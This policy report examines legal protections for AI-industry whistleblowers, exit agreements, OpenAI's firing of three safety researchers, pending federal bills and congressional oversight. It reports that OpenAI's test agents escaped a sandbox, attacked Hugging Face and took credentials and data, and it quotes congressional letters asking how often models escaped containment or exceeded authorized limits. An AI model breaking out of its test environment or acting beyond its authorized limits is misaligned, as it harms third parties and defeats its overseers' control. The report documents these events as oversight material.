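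A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects employees of intelligence contractors who report through certain official channels. It also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, but the executive branch enforces it, and the employee can't simply sue the company. Anyone in this position should speak to a lawyer with the right security clearance before reporting.

### Trade secrets

The design of a sandbox and almost anything about the model inside it may be trade secrets. Since 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) has given people immunity from federal and state trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. They must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

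Because the engineer suspects no violation, section 1833(b) offers no immunity for the technical details in the report, even though section 4712 may forbid the company to dismiss the engineer for reporting the danger. A lawsuit over those details might count as retaliation, but the engineer would have to win that argument. The engineer would be safer describing the danger without the design and letting the official ask for the rest.

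Even where the immunity applies, it covers only liability under trade secret law. It does not stop a company from firing an employee or allow employees to break into files they have no right to open.

### California and New York

Many frontier AI employees work in California, where Labor Code 1102.5 protects reports of suspected violations of federal, state or local law. It covers private employers broadly, whether or not they have a federal contract. But the engineer again can't think of a violation to report.

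That may be changing. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. His office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA reported that OpenAI replied that every major lab had encountered the same problem and that the suit appeared to single it out.

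No court has ruled on the allegations, but section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation. An engineer can cite the attorney general's theory to help show reasonable cause. Relying on the suit alone would still be risky, especially for a test that hasn't begun.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law written for frontier developers. Its whistleblower clauses protect warnings about danger as well as illegality, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who secures test environments has a good claim to coverage, while a colleague who prepares training data might not.

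The second limit is the size of the danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. As far as the public record shows, the Hugging Face breach did far less harm than that, so this part of the law might not have protected an employee who had predicted exactly what happened in July. To be protected, the employee would need reasonable cause to think that the escaped model could do harm on that scale.

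SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company promises isolated testing in its framework and knowingly runs the test without isolation, the engineer may still have a violation to report. That would satisfy SB 53's own whistleblower clauses. Because SB 53 is a state statute, section 1102.5 should also apply, which could protect employees outside the safety staff too. The engineer ought to read the company's published framework before deciding that no law applies.

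SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The company must give the employee monthly updates and regularly inform its officers and directors. Executives would then find it harder to claim they never saw a warning sent through that channel.

New York's Labor Law 740 is the simplest fit. It protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without requiring a violation of law, a federal contract or a billion dollars of damage. Sayidali and colleagues single it out as the exception among state laws, which mostly protect reports of illegality. Employees may report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress and its staff.

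New York's law usually requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem before they go to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. An engineer based in San Francisco can't normally rely on that law. Two people with the same job at the same developer, worried about the same test, can therefore have quite different protection because they work in different offices.

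### How agreements keep people quiet

Statutes that forbid retaliation work badly if employees believe they have signed away the right to speak. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, possibly even criticism based entirely on public facts. Some of these terms can't be enforced against an employee who reports to the government, but the employee may not know which ones, and may have to defend a lawsuit to find out.

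OpenAI's exit terms are the industry's best-documented example of restrictions on what former employees can say. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the departing employees, estimated that the nearly $2 million he stood to lose was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

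OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then released former employees from most of these promises. The company may well never have carried out the threat, but the threat could still deter employees, because when deciding whether to speak they could see only the document and what they might lose.

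Equity in an unlisted company gives the employer another kind of influence. The shares are hard to sell except in sales that the company organizes, and former OpenAI employees worried that OpenAI could exclude them from such sales. A promise not to cancel the shares doesn't entirely remove that worry.

The agreements' effect on public warnings is hard to measure because nobody can count the reports people chose not to make. In June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the Right to Warn group had made few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in a New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. That is plausible, but the signatories may also have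 had less to reveal than readers expected.

The 2024 complaint to the SEC, which The Washington Post reported that July, made several allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement terms had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards.

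The complainants asked the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy upheld employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had broken the law but did not establish that it had.

It relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over restrictive language, even though the agency knew of no employee whom the language had stopped. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held company, for making departing employees waive whistleblower rewards, so the rule may also apply to AI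 developers that aren't publicly traded.

The rule would prevent the company from using an agreement to block the engineer's report to the SEC about misleading investors, but it wouldn't cover a call to a congressional committee about the sandbox. The contractor laws offer stronger protection against such agreements, because no agreement can waive the rights and remedies they provide, but they apply only if the report qualifies.

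### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company fired someone for breaching confidentiality or in retaliation. The company confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety or on making models behave as people intend.

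Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had been promoting an agreement among AI companies to keep visible the reasoning that models write out as they work through a problem. Researchers can sometimes read that reasoning and notice that a model plans to misbehave. All three said they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control.

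The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in some chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

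OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had acknowledged in their public letter. It also said it was forgiving of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct," according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, without publishing details.

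The researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets before sharing it.

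Wang gave a different account, saying OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves it unclear what was. Greenblatt also denied being the source of any leak to The Information.

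OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the person who received it or the rule each researcher broke. No public evidence proves that any of the three leaked the Astra design. The researchers have not shown that their safety concerns caused the dismissals. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He was not in the room when executives decided.

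The circumstances are ambiguous. The Standard notes that all three had posted critical or alarming views about AI in September, and that Korbak had said he was happy OpenAI let him criticize it. This makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI was simply punishing public criticism, but it is weaker evidence about whether the company objected to how much its auditors were learning. The disappearing messages don't settle much either, since they may have removed evidence that would have helped either side, and Korbak called the setting a basic security practice. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to protect model designs, which Anthropic doesn't let its own employees share with METR.

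The October letter from Casar and his colleagues called the three "apparent whistleblowers," as Constantin reported, but that label does not give them legal protection. The published accounts describe conversations with METR and Greenblatt but no report to a government official. None of the statutes above clearly protects reports to an outside safety nonprofit, even one the company invited in.

Their internal warnings may help them more. SB 53 probably covers safety researchers, and it can protect a warning to a manager if the danger it describes is grave enough. The researchers would then have to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. If they did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The contractor laws and Sarbanes-Oxley use a similar test.

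That test helps employees, but they still need evidence of why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. In disputes like this one and the one over the three researchers, the employer holds most of the records that could show who is right.

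## The proposed federal law for AI whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers who warn about a serious danger even when their employer has broken no law. It would cover workers in every state, whether or not their employer is a listed company or a federal contractor. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It had not become law by early December 2026.

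The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements did much to prompt the proposed law. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that the dispute helped convince lawmakers and people in the industry that existing law had gaps. Grassley's office had obtained the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC's chair about those agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave a broader reason, saying he had long worried that technology companies know much more about the dangers of their products than regulators or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

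### What workers could report

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Its definition of an employer includes almost any business, of any size, that pays such a person for work, so the law would apply to a bank or hospital that uses AI as well as to OpenAI.

Workers could report two kinds of problem:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise.
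- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

In 2024, William Saunders described a clear example of a security vulnerability when he testified that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's best models. An employee reporting this would not have to show that anyone had taken a model. For either kind of problem, the employee would need only a reasonable belief, even if it turned out to be wrong.

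The employee could report to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Outside the company, the employee could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation. The bill doesn't mention congressional staff, whereas the contractor laws name committee representatives. A court would probably treat a call to committee staff as a report to the committee, but Congress could easily remove the doubt.

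The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside safety researchers. It would not have protected Jacob Coxon's post on X, or the conversations with METR and Ryan Greenblatt that preceded OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers.

### What would change for the engineer

Under this bill, the engineer who found a gap in the sandbox would not have to identify a federal contract or predict more than 50 deaths. The reference to national security would also help, because a model that can break into other organizations' networks is more clearly a matter of national security than of "public health."

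The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could still cause trouble. If the engineer tells a manager about the gap and the manager refuses to delay the test, the engineer has good evidence of a failure to respond and can go to Congress. An engineer who calls a committee first has a weaker case because the company can say it never had a chance to fix the problem. The case is also less clear if the company adds a monitor but leaves the gap open.

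In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues recommend that Congress delete this condition, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, so an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defense.

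The double burden is probably lighter than they suggest. The employee's reasonable belief can cover the company's response as well as the danger, so the employee would not have to prove the response was inadequate. But the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and an employee deciding whether to call Congress can't know how a court will later interpret the phrase. Three of the four authors praised the bill's danger standard in their August article without mentioning the condition about the company's response, which makes the protection sound simpler than it is.

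The engineer might avoid the problem by reporting the gap as a security vulnerability, since the definition of a vulnerability doesn't depend on how the company responded. This would work only if the gap could also let someone obtain the model, which isn't necessarily true of a gap that lets the model reach the internet.

### From a complaint to a court

An employee who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill uses the procedure and burdens of proof from the aviation industry's whistleblower law, as Sarbanes-Oxley does.

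The employee could sue in federal court after 180 days without a final decision, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. The aviation law allows only 90 days to file the complaint that must come before the lawsuit. The six years that Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers to file a claim applies to the lawsuit, not the complaint. Unless Congress sets a longer deadline for the complaint, an employee who waits a year to file one may lose the case because of the delay alone.

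An employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Someone who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for a year would receive $600,000 in back pay. The Labor Department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. The bill doesn't reward useful tips or fine employers.

No contract could waive these rights, not even an agreement to resolve disputes in private arbitration. Many employees sign such agreements when they are hired, and arbitration usually keeps a case out of public view.

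### Progress in Congress

Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions because it deals with employment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, wrote to the health committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. A matching House bill, H.R. 3460, went to the Education and Workforce Committee. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, advice to employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips, said bipartisan support gave the bills a better chance than more controversial proposals, but warned that budget negotiations could sidetrack them.

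In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly identical language as amendment no. 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also wrote that the amendment strengthened the bill by covering contractors, but the original text already covers independent contractors.

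A Senate amendment reaches the final law only if the Senate adopts it and negotiators from both chambers keep it when they reconcile their versions of the bill. Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that they might release the full package within days. Until they did, nobody outside the negotiations could confirm whether it included the whistleblower language. The White House often seeks changes at this stage, and companies can too. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that removed an earlier chip measure from the defense bill.

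In late September Grassley also asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The attempt failed, but Legal 500's account doesn't identify an objector or give a reason. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but its summary doesn't name them.

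One of the two bills was Senator John Kennedy's, which would require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to it on 16 September, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better first, and worried that an open-ended requirement would cover search engines and medical software. Grassley's bill may have been the other. Even if it was, Paul's reasons concern rules for building AI, and applying them to a bill about employment would be a guess.

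If the defense bill leaves out the language and neither chamber passes it separately, the proposal will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. A sponsor would then have to reintroduce it, and the committees would have to start over. The new Democratic majorities shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since half of the original Senate sponsors were Democrats.

### The contractor bill and the Great American AI Act

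A less famous bill got further. On 29 April 2026 the Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (S. 874), which Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had introduced with Grassley. It would amend the two existing contractor laws without creating any special rule for AI. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would make several changes that matter to AI developers with federal contracts:

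- Workers could refuse an order that would make them break a law or regulation related to a contract or grant.
- Federal officials would have no authority to ask a contractor to retaliate, and those who asked anyway could face discipline.
- Employers could not use an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute to keep a worker from using the law's own complaint process.
- The exception that leaves out many reports by intelligence contractors' employees would disappear.

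The last change could help an engineer who finds the sandbox gap while preparing a model for the National Security Agency.

The contractor bill might protect a warning more simply than Grassley's bill would if the employee's company clearly has a federal contract. It keeps the existing protection for reports of a substantial and specific danger, and that protection doesn't depend on how the employer responded. But the bill doesn't settle whether a warning about a purely commercial model qualifies, and it doesn't protect employees whose company has no federal contract or grant. When it passed the Senate, a House committee had unanimously approved a matching bill, but the full House still had to vote.

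The Great American AI Act also has whistleblower clauses. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released this 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that it shares several strengths with Grassley's bill: workers need only a reasonable belief, they can report inside or outside the company, and employers can't force the dispute into arbitration. But they praise the draft only "to an extent" and consider Grassley's proposal the strongest.

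The draft's prospects are hard to judge because its sponsors divided it into 11 bills for different committees. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none had reached the House floor, though Obernolte thought they could be recombined for a vote in December. The draft would also replace some state rules for frontier developers with federal ones. If it displaced the whistleblower clauses in California's SB 53, employees there would depend much more on the quality of the federal clauses. Gitau and colleagues cite a December 2025 letter in which a coalition of whistleblower groups supported Grassley's bill but opposed federal preemption.

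### What critics want to add

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but argue that its protection comes too late. Under the bill, a company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against an employee who had made a protected disclosure, but it could still write an agreement that appears to forbid such disclosures. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, which found that broad agreements discourage people from reporting even when a court would not enforce them.

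One paper proposes an AI version of SEC Rule 21F-17, under which a confidentiality agreement that impedes reporting to the SEC can itself be a violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. The paper acknowledges that companies still write such agreements, so a similar rule for AI would probably reduce the problem without ending it. Congress would also have to choose an agency to enforce the rule, since the bill gives the Labor Department authority only over retaliation complaints.

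They also want protection for people who test AI models but aren't employed by the developer. If a researcher at an outside evaluation group reported a developer to Congress, the bill would bar the group from firing that researcher. But it would not stop the developer from cutting off the group's access to its models. Nor would the bill protect unpaid academics who test models, because it restrains employers and they have none. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who receives access to a nonpublic system, or to safety information about it, under a written agreement.

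The third concern is equity, which the bill never mentions. Double back pay would not have replaced the vested equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing. The bill does forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment," and a court could read that to include taking back a former employee's shares. The court might also decide that shares in a private company are too speculative to value. Sayidali and colleagues would settle the question by adding one sentence that names equity clawbacks as retaliation. Of the proposed changes, this one seems to offer the most protection for the least effort.

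Gitau and colleagues' longer list includes several other changes:

- The law would cover breaches of state AI laws. At present, an employee who reported that a company had ignored its published safety framework under SB 53 would need some other ground for federal protection.
- Employers could not retaliate through an employee's visa or immigration status.
- Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer showed otherwise.
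- A company that retaliated could pay a fine of up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that would be up to $50 million for each violation.

### Trade secrets and security

Employers have good reasons to care about where a report goes. A developer's model designs are among its most valuable property, and Grassley's bill treats the theft of advanced AI as a danger worth reporting. Anyone who reads an accurate report of a security hole also learns where the hole is, so if a congressional office leaks the report before the company fixes the hole, it could help an attacker.

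The bill doesn't require the employee to report in confidence or the recipient to protect trade secrets. An employee can report to any member of Congress, whether or not the member's office can store technical material securely. Employers can reasonably ask for a confidential channel, especially when a report contains details that a foreign government would want.

The bill would not create a general right to disclose secrets. It covers only a "lawful act," and it would not protect someone who gave a model's design to a news site. The word "lawful" could also cause trouble for honest employees, because the existing immunity from trade secret claims applies only when someone reports a suspected violation of law. A company could argue that revealing secrets to report a danger that breaks no law was itself unlawful. Congress could help both employees and companies by extending the immunity to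 reports of danger made in confidence to an official.

The condition that critics most want to remove also has some merit. A company that fixes a security flaw the day it learns of it can fairly object if an employee still sends the details to a dozen congressional offices. But New York's rule that employees should usually tell a supervisor first is clearer, because they can follow it without guessing what a court will later consider an appropriate response.

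The employers' argument is strongest against protecting disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect these when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. An employee could be wrong about any of these conditions, and nobody can take back the details of a vulnerability once they are on the internet. Congress could limit the harm by protecting public warnings that a danger exists, but not the release of technical details someone would need to exploit it.

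The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to add AI risks to their internal reporting systems and train managers to handle reports, whether or not the bill passes. Employees who get a prompt answer from a manager have less reason to send confidential material to the federal government.

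## What Congress can do with a report

Congress can respond to an employee's report by asking questions publicly, taking sworn testimony and, if a company resists, legally demanding its records. Any member can take the early steps, but the stronger ones need a committee or a vote of the whole House or Senate, so they depend largely on which party holds the majority.

### From a tip to a letter

If the engineer who found a gap in the sandbox calls a committee's staff, an investigator will usually want to know who the caller is, whether they saw the problem themselves, and which documents or colleagues could confirm it. The staff must also decide whether the subject is within their committee's jurisdiction.

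If the tip holds up, the next step is usually a letter to the company. Careful staff protect the source by asking for more documents than the source described, such as every approval of a hacking test since January instead of just the memo about Monday's test.

Any member can send such a letter, but the company has no legal duty to answer it. The power to compel an answer belongs to the House and Senate as institutions, which delegate it to their committees, so extra signatures don't make a letter binding. Senators wrote to OpenAI in 2024 after whistleblowers disclosed its restrictive agreements. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, called the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. However, BakerHostetler's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight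 and Investigations* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that requests from this Congress may become the basis for subpoenas in the next.

Members can also ask the company to preserve its documents. The request is not an order, but federal law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an inquiry by either chamber or a committee. An executive who deletes records after learning of a committee's investigation therefore risks prosecution. The law less clearly covers a request from members acting on their own.

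A private briefing is often the quickest way to learn more. Company staff explain what happened and can discuss details they wouldn't reveal in public, but they usually don't speak under oath, and there may be no transcript. A transcribed interview is more formal. Committee staff question a witness in private and keep a full record of the answers.

### Hearings, subpoenas and contempt

Only a committee or subcommittee can hold an official hearing. The chair picks the subject and date and has the most say over the witnesses, although House rules let the minority party ask for a day with its own witnesses.

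The majority also decides which committee questions a witness. In early December 2026, House investigators interviewed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, after questions about how restricted chips had reached China. The Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee had kept that committee out of the interviews. Jim Himes, its senior Democrat, objected that the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it especially well placed to question Huang, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). In *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026), Democratic sources said their party had played no part in the decision.

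Many House committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while many Senate chairs need a committee vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. The Supreme Court has long held that a congressional inquiry must serve a legislative purpose and cannot exist only to expose or punish someone. A committee studying frontier AI should meet that test easily, because several bills on the subject are pending in Congress.

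Companies usually negotiate over a subpoena's scope and timing but eventually hand over the material, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Fallout* (2026). If a company refuses, the committee can ask its chamber to hold the company or an executive in contempt and refer the case to a federal prosecutor. Conviction can bring up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. During the House's January 6 investigation, it prosecuted Steve Bannon for defying a subpoena but declined to charge Mark Meadows.

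Either chamber can instead authorize a lawsuit, which doesn't depend on a prosecutor but can still take months. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed documents from the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, and he refused to comply. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court. In August, ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered him to produce them.

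### What Congress can get from the executive branch

A committee may learn as much from an agency as from the developer. It can subpoena CAISI's test results or call CAISI officials to testify, and the agency can't refuse merely because the public records law lets it withhold trade secrets from the public. Congress can also pass a law requiring regular reports, or attach conditions to an agency's budget. The law already requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, including classified ones. That requirement may cover some of the National Security Agency's work on AI models, but it doesn't cover every federal test of a model.

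Letters from individual members have the same weakness here as letters to companies. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, senators asked the administration which legal powers it planned to use to restrict models, and which officials would decide (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). None of the offices they wrote to immediately responded to a request for comment from CyberScoop, a news site. A 1928 law requires agencies to answer requests from any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five of the Senate's homeland security committee, so a minority party can use it. But in 2023 the Supreme Court vacated an appeals court ruling that had let members sue under the law, so it is unclear how much the law helps them.

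The White House can also claim executive privilege, which protects some presidential and internal discussions. In April 2019, a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, after a court fight and a settlement. A similar dispute over how the administration chose to restrict a model could outlast the model's commercial life.

Congress can avoid some of this by using the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO must evaluate a federal program when either chamber or a committee with jurisdiction asks. It has a right to see agency records and can sue to get them, and it employs a team of science and technology specialists. A committee could ask it whether CAISI has enough staff to test the models it receives, or what agencies do when an AI employee sends them a warning.

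GAO can often examine a federal contractor's records about the contract, but it has no general right to inspect a private company's files, so it couldn't insist on auditing a developer's commercial training run. Its studies also tend to take many months. They work well for finding out whether the government handles warnings properly, but are usually too slow to deal with a test that is only days away.

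### The letters about the Hugging Face breach

On 31 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee sent the company a letter asking for a briefing. The Republican chair, Andy Ogles, and the senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, both signed it (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. A chair's request deserves more attention than most because a chair can follow it with a hearing. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the briefing.

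On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House members sent OpenAI 23 questions, many with several parts. They also asked it to publish its logs, the technical records of what the agents had done, and set a deadline of 24 August. The letter, which the Office of Greg Casar (2026) released, included these questions:

- How often had models reached the internet from a test or training environment without permission?
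- How many times in the past year had a model used inside the company gone beyond its authorized limits, and how many of those events had OpenAI disclosed to any government body?
- Had anyone inside or outside the company warned that such an incident could happen?

More than 20 members sent a similar letter to Anthropic that day. In a third letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Johnson's spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk's requests for comment.

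OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar (2026) answered on 2 September that the reply was insufficient. By his account, OpenAI referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by outside investigators, and left out the logs. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged earlier "training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but didn't count or describe them. Casar listed nine unresolved points. For instance, OpenAI had not said how it had classified the models' risk before the test, whether it had told law enforcement, or what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took.

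The August letter seems to have produced little new information. Casar's reply contains striking facts, including that OpenAI's own systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and the company let the tests continue. But he took these from reports that OpenAI and its outside investigators had already published, and OpenAI might have released those reports without pressure from Congress. The letter was more useful for putting on record which questions the company would not answer.

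Casar's nine points did not include the question about prior warnings. He had little reason to single it out, because the Times did not report the two employees' emails to executives until late September. Either employee could have called his staff confidentially in August and told them which omission to press.

*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Greg Casar's office, says that Anthropic also did not fully answer most of the questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized environment. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to provide fuller answers.

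A member of Congress can turn an insider's remark into a formal question even when the insider never contacts Congress. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent OpenAI seven questions, with answers due on the 24th (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). An unnamed OpenAI employee had told Time that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Blumenthal quoted the remark and asked for a list of every case in which agents had escaped containment. He also asked why the company had released a model that was harder to monitor, citing a post by Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn.

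Blumenthal went further than the House members in asking about OpenAI's auditors and board. He asked whether the company had limited what outside investigators could see, and how it had missed nearly 20,000 posts by agents that researchers had since found on an abandoned German website. He also asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the board or the company had rejected any of the committee's advice.

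Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened his investigation the same week. Axios reported that he asked for answers to 16 questions and a wide range of documents by 1 October, and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reported that he also wanted internal communications about how executives had made their decisions. Those messages could show whether anyone had passed on an employee's warning. As chair of a Senate subcommittee, Hawley was much better placed to get a subpoena than the Democrats were, but he too began with a letter.

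Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, instead asked OpenAI to share information with federal cybersecurity agencies, which have specialists that a Senate office lacks. OpenAI responded publicly to both senators, saying it had investigated the incident thoroughly and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News.

The next House letter took longer. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported that Casar promised OpenAI a "demand for transparency" when news of the three dismissals broke. He sent it four weeks later, on 29 October. The signatories asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including with oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight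 was in place, and to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. OpenAI's answers were due on 13 November.

It is unclear whether OpenAI answered Hawley, Blumenthal or the October letter. A company can reply in private, and the members who receive the reply don't have to publish it. The footnote in OpenAI's August reply appears to contain the only information about the breach that the public learned only because a member of Congress wrote a letter.

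### What changes in January 2027

When the new Congress meets on 3 January, Democrats will control both chambers and the power to issue subpoenas. The National Law Review notes that they can't compel a company to answer until then. Law firms have long expected Democrats to use the interim to prepare.

Letters that members have already sent do not become subpoenas when their party wins a majority. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee but would still need its chair, probably Robert Garcia of California, to issue a subpoena. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when his party loses the Senate, and his Democratic successor will largely determine whether the committee continues his investigation. House subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress, and the new House would have to reissue any it wanted to enforce.

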